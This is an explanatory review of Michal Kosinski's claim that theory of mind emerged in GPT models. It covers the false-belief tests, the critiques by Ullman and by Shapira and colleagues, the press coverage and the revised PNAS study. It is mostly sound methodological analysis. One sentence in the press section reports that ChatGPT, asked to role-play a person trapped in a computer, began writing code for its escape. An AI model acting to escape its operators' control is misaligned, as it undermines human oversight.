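# Michal Kosinski's claim that theory of mind emerged spontaneously in large language models

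## The first preprint, February and March 2023

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that OpenAI's newest language models could solve story problems that psychologists use to test whether children understand other minds. He suggested that nobody had built this ability into the models and that it may have appeared on its own as they got better at language.

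Kosinski posted the preprint on 4 February and revised it on 10 February and again on 14 March, when he added results for the new GPT-4. Much later he retitled it, more soberly, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. He told Gilson (2023), in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, that he had earlier tried 20 variations of one test on early GPT models, got poor results and put the work on hold. In January 2023 he ran the test again on the latest releases, and "suddenly, the model started getting all of those tasks right".

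### Theory of mind and how psychologists test it

Theory of mind (ToM) is the ability to attribute unobservable mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to others. Psychologists usually test it with scenarios in which someone holds a false belief. If Anna is right about where her keys are, a child can predict where she will look just by knowing where the keys are. If she is wrong, the child's answer shows whether the child is relying on Anna's belief or on the keys' actual location.

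Kosinski used the two best-known false-belief tasks. In the unexpected-transfer task (also called the Sally–Anne or Maxi task), someone moves an object while its owner is away. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, describe the 1983 original, in which Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes off to play, his mother moves it to a drawer, and the child being tested has to say where Maxi will look. In the unexpected-contents task (also called the Smarties task), a container's label doesn't match its contents. For example, a child finds candies in a crayon box and has to predict what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think it contains.

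Three-year-olds mostly fail these tasks, and they consistently make the same mistake. They say Maxi will look in the drawer because that is where the chocolate is. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that children give the right answer half the time at 44 months and about three-quarters of the time at 56 months. The two tasks were equally hard.

To give such a task to a language model, a researcher has to turn the question into an unfinished sentence. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, based on patterns in an enormous amount of writing. After a story about a cat in a box, followed by the words "The cat jumps out of the", it might assign "box" a probability of 100 per cent and "basket" practically none. To write more than one word, the model adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the process. Kosinski set the "temperature", which controls how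 random the choice is, to zero, so that the model nearly always chose the most likely word.

### Earlier results

People had tried this before, with little success. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, computer-generated stories in which people walk in and out of rooms while objects change places. Given a few solved examples, its largest version correctly answered 90 to 100 per cent of the questions about where the objects were, but never more than 60 per cent of those about where people thought the objects were (guessing would have scored 50). Sap and colleagues concluded that these abilities "do not emerge automatically" in large language models.

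Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, reached a milder verdict. They wrote new transfer stories, in half of which the character sees the object move, and tested text-davinci-002, the January 2022 version of GPT-3. It favoured the right place 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for human readers. (The human figure excludes nearly half of the 1,156 participants, most of them for failing simple attention checks. With them included, humans did no better than the model.) GPT-3 was therefore above chance but apparently still less accurate than attentive adults, although by Trott and colleagues' estimate it had been trained on about 2,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has encountered.

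### The experiment

The classic stories might have been in the models' training data, so research assistants who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote new ones, 20 of each type. Each story came with three unfinished sentences. One was a comprehension prompt, which tested whether the model could identify what was true in the story, and the other two were belief prompts, which tested whether it could identify what the character believed. The model received the story again with each prompt, without its answers to the other prompts.

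Each story also had a reversed version in which the two key objects or places were swapped, which swapped the correct answers too. A model answered three prompts on each version and earned credit for the task only if it got all six right. Guessing at random between the two words would achieve that about once in 64 tries.

This strict rule guards against guessing but leaves another shortcut open. The character holds a false belief in both versions of all 40 tasks, so a model that always completed the belief prompts with whichever word was untrue would have received full marks. Kosinski removed this shortcut only in a later revision, by adding true-belief controls, which are stories in which the character's belief should be correct.

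Kosinski's first worked example describes a bag full of popcorn, with no chocolate in it, that is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before and cannot see into, and reads the label. Kosinski gave this story to text-davinci-003 (davinci-003 from here on), the OpenAI model of November 2022 that he called GPT-3.5. When the prompt had Sam open the bag and see what it was full of, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100 per cent. When the prompt began "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent and went on to write that Sam was mistaken.

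Kosinski noted that the word "believes" in that prompt might give away the answer, since there is little reason to mention what Sam believes unless she is wrong. Trott and colleagues had found a similar bias in text-davinci-002. Sentences with "thinks" shifted it towards the object's old location, while sentences about where the character goes to fetch the object shifted it towards the actual location. The other belief prompt therefore avoided the word: "She is delighted that she has found this bag. She loves eating". Here davinci-003 gave "chocolate" a probability of 82 per cent and "popcorn" 14 per cent, which is less lopsided but still clearly favours the label.

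In the other example, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John comes back. Davinci-003 predicted with 100 per cent probability that the cat would jump out of the box. It predicted with 98 per cent probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket, and with the same probability that he will look for it there, and added that he would not find it. The result is a little less impressive because the story's last sentence states that John does not know what happened while he was away, and Wellman and colleagues found that children, too, do better when a task makes the character's state of mind more salient.

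### Sentence by sentence

Kosinski also gave davinci-003 the two stories one sentence at a time and recorded how the probabilities changed. For the prompt about the contents of the bag, "popcorn" rose to about 70 per cent after the opening sentence and then climbed to 100. For the prompt about what Sam loves eating, "popcorn" led at first, but "popcorn" and "chocolate" each reached about 50 per cent as the sentences about the label and about Sam finding an unfamiliar bag were added. After the sentence saying that she cannot see inside, "chocolate" jumped to about 80 per cent. Finally, Kosinski added a sentence in which she opens the bag and looks, and "popcorn" rose to nearly 100 per cent.

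By this account, the jump to 80 per cent comes one sentence before Sam reads the label, when she has no particular reason to expect chocolate. A human reader would probably assume that she had already noticed the label, so the early jump is not strong evidence against Kosinski's claim. But it leaves open whether the curve follows what Sam has learned or some cue in the wording, such as "cannot see".

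Kosinski lengthened the cat story. John puts the cat in the basket, Mark moves it to the box while John watches, John puts it back, and Mark then moves it again while John is away. The model's probability that John would look in the basket rose to 80 per cent, fell to 10, rose again, and stayed high after the last move. This rules out the explanation that the model simply expects people to look where they themselves last put a thing, because the probability would then not have fallen when Mark moved the cat in front of John. Mark's first move is also the closest the preprint comes to a true-belief control, since John's belief is correct at that point and the model's prediction follows the cat, but it is only one moment in one story.

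### The scrambled stories

To check whether the model could be relying on how often each word occurs, Kosinski randomly shuffled the words of each example story 10,000 times and put the intact prompts after each jumble. If word counts were enough, the model should have kept answering correctly.

When Kosinski shuffled the words of the popcorn story, davinci-003 did not solve the task. Shuffling erases the difference between the original and the reversed version, so he averaged the rates of the two response patterns that could count as correct. The result was 3 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for choosing randomly between the two words. With the shuffled cat story, the model gave the correct set of three answers 11 per cent of the time, again slightly below chance. Kosinski concluded that the responses depended on the information in the story, not merely on its vocabulary.

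For the cat story, his own counts are evidence against that conclusion. In 67 per cent of the shuffled versions the model answered "basket" to all three prompts, and in another 11 per cent it answered "box" for the cat's location and "basket" for both belief prompts, so it gave both correct belief answers in 78 per cent of them. The likely reason is that the intact story contains "basket" three times and "box" only twice. Shuffling mainly disrupted the model's answer about where the cat really is. In the popcorn story each key word occurs twice, so the check is effective there, but it excludes only the crudest shortcut. Shuffling removes grammar and word order along with the plot, so it cannot distinguish a model that tracks beliefs from one that has learned the usual shape of a story about a mistaken person.

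### The scores

The table shows the February results alongside those in the March version of *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. It also shows which children Kosinski compared each model to.

| Model | February score | Children, February | March score | Children, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-001 (first large GPT-3) | about 30% | below age 5 | about 40% | age 3½ |
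| davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | age 7 | 70% | age 6 |
| davinci-003 (November 2022) | 100% transfer, 85% contents | age 9 | 95% transfer, 85% contents | age 7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | not yet released | – | 100% transfer, 90% contents | above age 7 |

Smaller and older models, including GPT-1 and GPT-2, solved virtually none of the tasks. Across both types of task, davinci-003 averaged 92.5 per cent in February and 90 per cent in March, and GPT-4 averaged 95 per cent.

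The age Kosinski assigned to davinci-003 fell from nine to seven in five weeks, mainly because he changed his source for the children's results. In February he took them from Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter (2012), *The Mind Behind the Message*, and in March from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues. The model's score barely moved, from 37 of 40 to 36, because it failed one more transfer task. Davinci-002 scored 70 per cent both times, yet its assigned age still fell by a year. A score of 43 per cent matched five-year-olds in February and children of three and a half in March.

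Neither yardstick deserves much trust here. Peterson and colleagues tested 68 typically developing Australian children on a six-step scale, in which a single task with a misleading container measured false belief. Their youngest group had 23 children with an average age of four and three-quarters. If those are Kosinski's five-year-olds, then 43 per cent of them is ten children. The meta-analysis uses far more data, but the ages Kosinski took from it are puzzling. Wellman and colleagues estimated that children were about 75 per cent correct before their fifth birthday, yet he matched a score of 70 per cent with six-year-olds.

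Kosinski argued that his format was in some ways harder than the children's. The models had no toys or pictures to help them, had to solve several variants of each task, and had to supply a word where children often only choose between two. These points are all true, but the more the two tests differ, the less sense it makes to use the chart to assign a model an age.

The rise in scores from almost nothing to 95 per cent, under a six-out-of-six rule, reflects a real change in what the models could do with these stories. It was less clear how far that change extended beyond them. When Sap and colleagues tested GPT-4 on their own stories later that March, without giving it solved examples, it answered 59 per cent of the mental-state questions correctly.

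### The argument for emergence

To explain the rise, Kosinski hypothesized that ToM had emerged spontaneously as a by-product of training on language. People often write about what others think, want and wrongly believe, and a model trained to predict the next word will predict such writing better if it can keep track of who believes what. To understand his example, "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a reader has to grasp that Floriane may not think this and that Akasha may be unhappy.

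Kosinski could point to other abilities that had emerged without anyone planning them. Networks trained to recognise images had also learned to count, and language models had picked up arithmetic and translation. In people, ToM correlates with language skill and develops late in those with little exposure to language. Finally, he knew of no evidence that anyone had engineered ToM into these models, and of no research showing that anyone knew how.

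Sap and colleagues had looked at the same training material and expected the opposite. They argued that writers leave out what their readers already know and mostly follow one main character, so models may learn little from ordinary text about what the other characters are thinking. If so, more text would not help much.

Even if nobody engineered the ability, the inference that it came from language is shaky. By the estimates that Kosinski used, davinci-001, davinci-002 and davinci-003 all have 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Scores therefore rose from about 40 per cent to 90 per cent with no growth in size, but the training had changed. OpenAI had tuned davinci-002 to follow instructions, and had tuned davinci-003 further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers steer its behaviour. Trott and colleagues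 excluded models trained with human feedback from their study because the training signal for such models is arguably no longer just the statistics of language. In their tests, the plain davinci model scored 60.4 per cent and the instruction-tuned davinci-002 scored 73.4 per cent.

None of this means OpenAI set out to teach its models about false beliefs. Kosinski could be right that nobody aimed at ToM even if he was wrong about where it came from. But he had no experiment that varied the training and held the rest fixed, and OpenAI did not disclose enough about its data for an outsider to run one on these models.

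### The dilemma

Kosinski anticipated the objection that davinci-003 might have solved the tasks by exploiting some pattern in the language, without ToM. He allowed that this was possible, but noted that the psychologists who designed the tasks would have to have missed the pattern. And if a machine can pass by using it, he asked, "how can we be sure that humans cannot do so, too?" By this argument, either the models have ToM, or the tests do not measure it and decades of work with children need re-examination. In February he presented the hidden pattern first and emergence as the alternative. In March he reversed the order and wrote that a ToM-like ability had "likely" emerged.

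If passing the test is good enough evidence for infants and apes, consistency seems to require that it be good enough for GPT-3. A sceptic who refuses from the start to attribute beliefs to a language model has to count its success against the test, which is why the argument is clever. Trott and colleagues, who discuss the same choice, found persuasive arguments on both sides.

But they also describe a third option, that a test can be valid for people and invalid for language models if the two reach their answers in different ways. Preschoolers have not absorbed hundreds of billions of words, so they cannot use a shortcut that depends on having done so, and their success can still mean what psychologists took it to mean. Whether people and models do differ in this way is an empirical question that scores alone cannot settle. Trott and colleagues credit roughly this position to the psychologist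 Tomer Ullman, who later that February showed that small changes to Kosinski's stories could reverse the model's answers.

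## Rebuttals and press coverage in 2023

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed a few details in Kosinski's two examples, the bag of popcorn and the cat in the basket, so that the character should no longer be fooled. Davinci-003 mostly answered as if nothing had changed.

### Eight altered stories

Ullman, of Harvard University, kept Kosinski's set-up and wrote four variations on each story. The table gives the model's probabilities for the two belief prompts. In the cat stories, the "old place" is where John left the cat and the "new place" is where Mark put it.

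| Change to the story | Prompt with "believes" or "thinks" | Other belief prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate 95%, popcorn 0% | popcorn 58%, chocolate 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate 98%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 78%, popcorn 15% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | chocolate 97%, popcorn 2% | chocolate 81%, popcorn 13% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate 87%, popcorn 10% | chocolate 63%, popcorn 35% |
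| The cat's containers are transparent | old place 94%, new place 0% | old place 90%, new place 2% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | old place 97%, new place 0% | old place 74%, new place 25% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | old place 97%, new place 0% | old place 94%, new place 3% |
| The prompts ask about Mark, who moved the cat himself | old place 99%, new place 1% | old place 54%, new place 43% |

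When the bag is transparent, Sam still reads the label, but she can see the popcorn inside. Davinci-003 nevertheless gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent after "She believes that the bag is full of". On the prompt about what Sam loves eating, it favoured popcorn. Ullman at first reported that this second answer was wrong too, but corrected the mistake in a later version. His original text had an extra space before "Sam finds the bag", and with that space the model did favour chocolate, at 53 per cent. It is hard to believe that the model was working out what Sam could see if a stray space could change its answer. But the slip is also a reason to be careful with any single probability in this debate, including Ullman's.

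The question about Mark adds almost nothing to the original story. John and Mark both come back, and the model has to say where Mark thinks the cat is. Although Mark put it in the box, davinci-003 assigned "basket" a probability of 99 per cent. Ullman suspected that training on so many Sally–Anne stories had led the model to predict that people look for things where they are not. The wording may have contributed, since the last sentence now states that "they" don't know what happened while they were away, which includes Mark as well as John. On the second prompt, the model was close to undecided.

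The story in which Sam cannot read is also a little unfair, because she has no reason to expect either snack. Ullman asked only that the model not answer "chocolate", but neither of the two words he tracked is really correct. He gave no figures for how people answer any of the eight stories. The clearest cases are probably those in which Sam has a trustworthy friend or packed the bag herself.

Davinci-003 was not simply assuming that everyone is always wrong, because in Kosinski's longer cat story its prediction had changed to match the cat's new location when Mark moved it in front of John. Ullman tried more variations than he published, and noticed that the model's answer depended heavily on whether a character read the label at the end of the story. Perhaps the model had learned what usually follows when a character reads a label, and could not adjust when another detail made the label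 irrelevant.

### What a few failures can show

By Kosinski's count in March, davinci-003 had solved 36 of 40 tasks, so a few odd failures could be treated as outliers. Ullman argued against this by analogy with a machine that gets 100 sums like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely at 213 × 261. Its average is above 99 per cent, but the one failure suggests that it memorised a list of answers and never learned to multiply. If anything, the analogy understates the problem with davinci-003, because 213 × 261 is harder than 3 × 7, whereas most of the altered stories ought to be easier than the originals, since the character's belief is true.

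Kosinski replied in a later revision of his paper. He objected that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight stories that the model failed, which does not show how often it fails. He compared tasks a model cannot solve to white swans and tasks it can solve to black ones, and argued that a few white swans do not prove that there are no black ones or show the ratio between them.

Kosinski is right about the ratio, but Ullman was questioning whether the model's correct answers were good evidence of theory of mind, not estimating a ratio. If davinci-003 predicts that Sam expects chocolate when she cannot see into the bag, and also when a friend has told her about the popcorn or she put it there herself, then the first prediction is poor evidence that the model inferred what she knew. Kosinski in effect accepted this point when he added true-belief controls to every task, which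 cut davinci-003's score from 90 per cent to 20.

Kosinski also argued that no study can prove that a model lacks ToM, because failing to find something does not prove it absent. This is correct but does little to weaken Ullman's criticism. Ullman had concluded only "Probably not", and he had argued for starting from the presumption that the ability is absent, since people are prone to see minds where there are none. Kosinski was making a positive claim, and testing it would be pointless if no pattern of failures could count against it.

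Kosinski's best reply was that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to ToM. Underprivileged children failed a question on an intelligence test because they did not know what a "regatta" was. Davinci-003 might likewise have failed the stories with see-through containers because it did not understand transparency. The 58 per cent it gave "popcorn" on the second prompt does not refute this, because Ullman had also dropped the sentence saying that Sam cannot see inside the bag, and in Kosinski's sentence-by-sentence run the two snacks were already equally likely before that sentence. Ullman also allowed that the story with the cat on the box might show a weak grasp of "in" and "on" instead of a failure of ToM. But this defence covers at most three of the eight stories. The story that asks where Mark thinks the cat is, for example, does not require an understanding of transparency.

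### Fifteen models and six tests

By then, other researchers had measured how often models fail such stories. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, by Shapira, Levy and colleagues, appeared in May 2023. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. Following Ullman's list, the researchers wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's 40 stories and asked several GPT models the belief questions as multiple choice.

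On Kosinski's original transfer stories, GPT-4 answered 97.5 per cent of the belief questions correctly. It scored 83.3 per cent when someone had told the character about the move, so it had largely overcome one of the problems Ullman found in davinci-003. It scored 68.8 per cent when the question concerned the other person in the story, and zero when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them. There were only about 13 stories for each kind of change, but a score of zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

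The older davinci-002 scored 66.7 per cent with transparent containers and 71.4 per cent with "on". The older model is unlikely to have understood transparency if GPT-4 did not, so the "regatta" defence looks weak for GPT-4. Shapira and colleagues suggested two other causes. The first is that people seldom write that someone believes an obvious truth, so a model trained on their writing tends to predict a surprise. The second is that developers had trained the newer models to be helpful, which may have led the models to treat every detail as relevant, including an unnecessary label. The format may also have mattered, since each question followed a solved example from another collection of false-belief stories. Kosinski's later controls, which also included transparent containers, lowered GPT-4's score only from 95 per cent to 75 per cent.

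The altered stories were one of six tests that Shapira and colleagues used to compare 15 models. Another has questions about the feelings and intentions of two triangles and a circle that move around a box, and the best model scored 96 per cent on it. In a test of faux pas, the model has to identify when someone has said something they shouldn't have, such as telling your hosts that you like every cake except apple pie when they have just baked one. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent on this test, which is worse than always giving the most common answer.

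They also compared Kosinski's stories with ToMi, the computer-generated stories that Sap and colleagues used in 2022. They rewrote 30 ToMi stories as unfinished sentences, like Kosinski's, and davinci-003 scored 10 per cent on them and 87 per cent on his. GPT-4 scored 20 and 87 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because ToMi also includes questions about what one character thinks another character thinks. Without those questions, davinci-003 scored 21 per cent and GPT-4 scored 52. ToMi's prose is also odd ("The boots is in the bathtub"), which may have lowered the scores by a few more points. Even so, the gap is large, and ToMi includes stories in which the character has not been fooled, while Kosinski's set had none at that time.

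Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models had some theory of mind (ToM) abilities but not robust ones, which seems right. They went too far in adding that a model that fails even one ToM task does not have ToM in general, since attentive adults got about one in six of Trott and colleagues' questions wrong.

Maarten Sap, a co-author of that paper, described a similar result in an article for Discover Magazine, *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* (Cottier, 2023). He had asked models more than 1,300 questions about what characters were thinking, and GPT-4 got 60 per cent right. This is presumably the 59 per cent that Sap and colleagues had reported in March. He thought the models were "really easily tricked into using all the context", whether or not it was relevant. He doubted that more text scraped from the web would help, and thought the models might need specially written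 material with plenty of dialogue.

### Memorised answers

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, AI researchers at New York University, had raised a different objection in a February post titled *How Not to Test GPT-3*. According to Gilson, they suggested that GPT's training data had included articles describing such tests, so the model "may have memorized" the answers. In one of their own examples, a woman's brother moves her bookmark from page 120 to page 60 while she is out of the room. Readers complained that she might see the bookmark when she comes back. One reader removed her return from the story, and ChatGPT then gave the right answer.

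Kosinski told Gilson that he had customised his tests so that they would be unfamiliar to the models. That is a good answer to the charge that the models had memorised particular stories, but they could still have memorised the plot. Shapira and colleagues compared two of the unexpected-contents stories, one about a bottle of beer labelled "wine" and the other about a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files". The objects are different, but the sentences serve the same functions in almost the same order. A model that had memorised the plot from published examples would only need to fill in new nouns.

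Kosinski later argued that a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt a memorised solution to the reversed versions and the true-belief controls. The reversed versions are weak evidence for this, because swapping the two nouns does not change the plot. The controls are much better evidence, but the experiment that made the news did not include them.

He added that some exposure to similar stories is inevitable and "central to our argument", since children also seem to develop ToM partly through stories about people with differing beliefs. This is a fair defence of the view that the models have the ability, because an ability learned from examples is still an ability. It is a weaker defence of the view that the ability emerged spontaneously, because a model trained on hundreds of articles describing the Sally–Anne test and explaining the answer would have received something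 close to instruction, even if nobody at OpenAI intended it.

Shapira and colleagues called claims of emergence unfounded and, as long as the training data stayed secret, unfalsifiable. The models might have picked up the skill from related datasets, descriptions of the tests or conversations with users. This was plausible because OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test questions from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, and one of the six tests that Shapira and colleagues used comes from that collection. This doesn't show that the models learned false-belief tasks from published examples, and nobody outside the company could check whether they had.

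### Ullman's answer to the dilemma

Ullman thought a later model might well pass his variations. By the time a critic has shown that one system lacks an ability, he argued, people are claiming it for the next. He compared this work to the punishment of the Danaides, who in Greek myth must fill a leaking basin. He also declined to publish a systematic set of altered stories because he thought a model could train on them and pass without anyone learning what it had understood. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers for probably having caused some of this trouble already.

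He therefore wanted an answer to Kosinski's dilemma (either the models have ToM or the tests do not measure it) that would hold even if a model scored perfectly. He argued that people judge minds by what produced the behaviour as well as by the behaviour itself. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who wishes you a nice day, but not to ignore a recording set off by a sensor in a doorway. Children learn from far less language than the models do and probably work differently inside, so a psychologist can trust the false-belief task for children and still doubt what it shows about a machine.

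This dissolves the dilemma, because it describes a consistent position that Kosinski had left out. But it only permits us to doubt the machine, without showing that we should. We can dismiss the recording because we know how it works. Nobody knew davinci-003 that well, and Ullman admitted that it is difficult to know what is inside these models. He used altered stories to get around that problem, looking for cases in which a shortcut and real belief tracking would give different answers. If a model passed enough of those cases, the doubt would need some other support.

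Kosinski asked Gilson why a "silicon brain" should not do what a human brain does, given that both consist of very simple parts. Ullman also believed that computers could in principle reproduce any human mental ability, but he thought it more promising to combine language models with programs designed to reason about beliefs than to wait for ToM to emerge from training on more text.

### Other experts

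The most enthusiastic support came from Microsoft, where Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues tested GPT-4 and concluded in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in March 2023, that it "has a very advanced level of theory of mind". Shapira and colleagues pointed out that this rested on ten examples. Kosinski made much the same complaint about Ullman's eight stories, but it is more damaging to the GPT-4 claim, because ten successes cannot rule out a shortcut unless someone has designed the tests to do so, while a single well-chosen failure can expose one.

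Gilson reports that Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told *The New York Times* that proving the models had ToM would take more "careful and rigorous" testing. By May, results from Shapira and colleagues had supported her view.

The complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell accepted that the models were doing something real but objected to calling it theory of mind. In a comment that HOLO's *Do Large Language Models Display Emergent Theory of Mind?* reprinted, she wrote that language models were already known to keep track of "variables and attributes in simple stories", and that the label was "vast over-interpretation". In her view, davinci-003 might store the fact that John left the cat in the basket much as it stores the colour of the basket. A defender could reply that keeping a separate record of what John has seen is most of what a false-belief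 task requires. But this record did not change when John came home to a transparent box with the cat in it, which weakens that reply.

### The press

Kosinski's preprint hedged its claim in the title ("May Have") and throughout the text ("ToM-like ability"), and it offered hidden language patterns as another explanation. Discover Magazine's *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind* (2023), published on 17 February, has no hedge in its headline, but its text says that ToM "seems" to have emerged and explains the alternative. It quotes no outside expert. It also claims that if the language-pattern explanation is true, our understanding of other minds is an illusion, whereas Kosinski had only asked how we can be sure that people don't solve the tasks without ToM.

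Other outlets made stronger claims. IFLScience wrote that ChatGPT had not been trained for such tasks, "suggesting the ability emerged spontaneously". Saxena's TechRadar headline began *ChatGPT is only 2 months old* and went on to credit the chatbot with "a brain of a 9-year old". Kosinski had compared only scores on two kinds of story, and by mid-March he had lowered the age to seven. But the comparison with nine-year-olds came from his own abstract, which also labelled the model "ChatGPT/davinci-003".

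Stanford's own interview, which Gilson published on 5 April, was more restrained. It described the models as having apparently acquired "something resembling theory of mind" and included the views of Marcus, Davis and Gopnik. Kosinski's remark in the interview, "I don't claim that it's conscious", was about a separate, informal experiment, not the false-belief study. He had asked ChatGPT to play a person trapped inside a computer, and it had started writing code for its escape.

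By May the coverage had turned sceptical, and it sometimes exaggerated the models' failures rather than their abilities. Cottier wrote that Ullman's changes had confused "even the strongest AI models", but Ullman had tested only davinci-003, and GPT-4 had been out for seven weeks when Cottier wrote.

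## The revised study and its publication in PNAS, August 2023 to November 2024

Kosinski posted four more versions of his paper between August 2023 and November 2024, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published it online on 29 October 2024. In the revisions he added true-belief controls, the kind of story Ullman had used to challenge his claim. Davinci-003, the model behind the original headlines, went from solving 90 per cent of the tasks to 20 per cent, and GPT-4 went from 95 per cent to 75 per cent.

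### Eight stories per task

The revised study still has 40 tasks, 20 of each type, but each task now has eight stories: one in which the character holds a false belief, three true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four. A comprehension prompt and a belief prompt follow each story, so a model must complete all 16 sentences correctly to get credit for a task. In the popcorn story, the belief prompt now has Sam telling a friend what she has found, which avoids the telltale word "believes".

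In the controls for the contents tasks, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, or someone tells her what is in it, or the label is correct. In the controls for the transfer tasks, John is there when Mark moves the cat, or someone tells John about the move, or the cat stays where John left it. In all of these controls, the character should have a correct belief.

A model that always predicts that the character is wrong would have received full marks in March 2023. Under the new rule it still completes the two false-belief stories correctly, but it gets the belief prompt wrong in all six control stories, so it scores 10 out of 16 and earns no credit. A model that ignores beliefs and always reports where things are gets 14 out of 16 and also earns no credit. This is the best argument for such a harsh rule, because an ordinary average would award 88 per cent to a model that never accounts for mistaken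 beliefs. Guessing between the two key words would solve a task about once in 65,000 tries.

The controls include two of Ullman's changes, the trustworthy friend and the phone call. They also have Sam look into the bag, which is the simplest way of seeing what a container holds. They leave out transparent containers, the cat sitting on top of the box, and the question about what Mark thinks. Kosinski does mention davinci-003 "failing true-belief controls involving transparent containers", but he seems to mean Ullman's stories.

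These gaps matter because GPT-4 had scored zero on Shapira and colleagues' transfer stories with transparent containers or with the object on the container. The published 75 per cent therefore comes from a test without the changes on which GPT-4 had done worst. Pang, Pang and colleagues were still asking for a transparent-container test the following summer, in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025).

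### Scores and titles

The table compares the published version with the one from March 2023. The ages are those of the children whose scores Kosinski matched to each model.

| Version | Title | Test | davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Matching age (davinci-003; GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* | 2 stories and 6 prompts per task, no controls | 90% | 95% | 7; above 7 |
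| October 2024 (PNAS) | *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* | 8 stories and 16 prompts per task, with controls | 20% | 75% | 3; 6 |

In between, Kosinski changed "May Have" in the title to "Might Have", which hardly weakened the claim. The final title dropped the claim and names only a test. The abstracts changed less. In the last preprint, he still raised the "intriguing possibility" that ToM "may have spontaneously emerged as a byproduct" of better language skills. In the PNAS abstract, he dropped "spontaneously" and wrote that "ToM-like ability", rather than ToM itself, may have emerged "as an unintended by-product".

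He posted that last preprint on 4 November 2024, six days after the PNAS paper came out, so he may have softened the wording more because of the journal than because he had changed his mind. Either way, "unintended" is the better word, because it means only that nobody was trying to produce the ability, which is the part of the hypothesis he could best defend. But in both abstracts he still attributes the ability to improving language skills, and he had no experiment that separated their effect from that of other changes in training. Kosinski did not mention emergence in the PNAS paper's short significance statement.

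### What brought the scores down

In his discussion, Kosinski attributes davinci-003's whole fall, from 90 per cent of tasks solved to 20, to the controls. But his supplementary figures show that part of it came from corrections that reviewers had recommended to the original stories. On the corrected false-belief stories alone, without any controls, davinci-003 solved 60 per cent of the tasks. The corrections therefore account for 30 points of the fall (from 36 tasks to 24) and the controls for the other 40 (from 24 to 8).

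The first 30 points are more surprising. Without controls, the corrected tasks have only four prompts each, compared with six in March, so they should have been easier to pass. But davinci-003 did much worse, which suggests that something in the original wording had been leading it to the right answers.

Random errors could account for the other 40 points, because a model that makes them will solve fewer tasks when each task has more prompts. If davinci-003 solved 60 per cent of tasks with four prompts, and its errors were random and independent, it should have solved only about 13 per cent of tasks with sixteen. Its score of 20 per cent therefore does not by itself show that it tended to assume people were wrong. Ullman's stories are still better evidence of that tendency, because the model often gave the wrong word a probability above 90 per cent, which doesn't look like random error.

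For davinci-003, the new results support nearly everything the critics had said. Kosinski had objected that Ullman's argument lacked a failure count. Kosinski's own controls supplied one, and it favored Ullman's view. The results also undercut the original announcement, because davinci-003 was the best model Kosinski had tested in February 2023, and with these stories and controls it would have solved only one task in five.

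GPT-4, however, solved 30 of the 40 tasks, while a model following either of the two simple habits described above would have solved none. To get all 16 prompts right, a model has to give different answers about Sam depending on whether she has looked in the bag or heard what is in it. Whether or not this counts as theory of mind, GPT-4 could do it for most of these stories, and the critics' evidence about davinci-003 does not explain that result.

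Kosinski wrote that GPT-4's much smaller drop underscored "the robustness of its predictions". This is fair for the contents tasks, since GPT-4 solved 90 per cent of them in both March 2023 and the final test. Its entire drop came from the transfer tasks, where it fell from 100 per cent to 60. A change in the model could explain part of that fall, since the final test used the June 2023 release of GPT-4 and the March test used an earlier one.

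In *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, an article for the news site PsyPost, Dolan (2025) attributes the gap between the two types to the extra demands of following several places and actions. But in March GPT-4 had solved all 20 transfer tasks, which also involved many places and actions. Wellman and colleagues also report that children find the two types equally hard. The controls or the corrected wording are likelier causes. The gap may also be partly luck, since one this wide (18 of 20 solved against 12 of 20) would occur by chance about one time in 15.

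### Two weak supports

Across the 11 models, scores on the two types of task had a correlation of .98, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Kosinski took this to mean that the test is reliable and that a single factor, such as "an ability to detect false belief", drives performance on both types.

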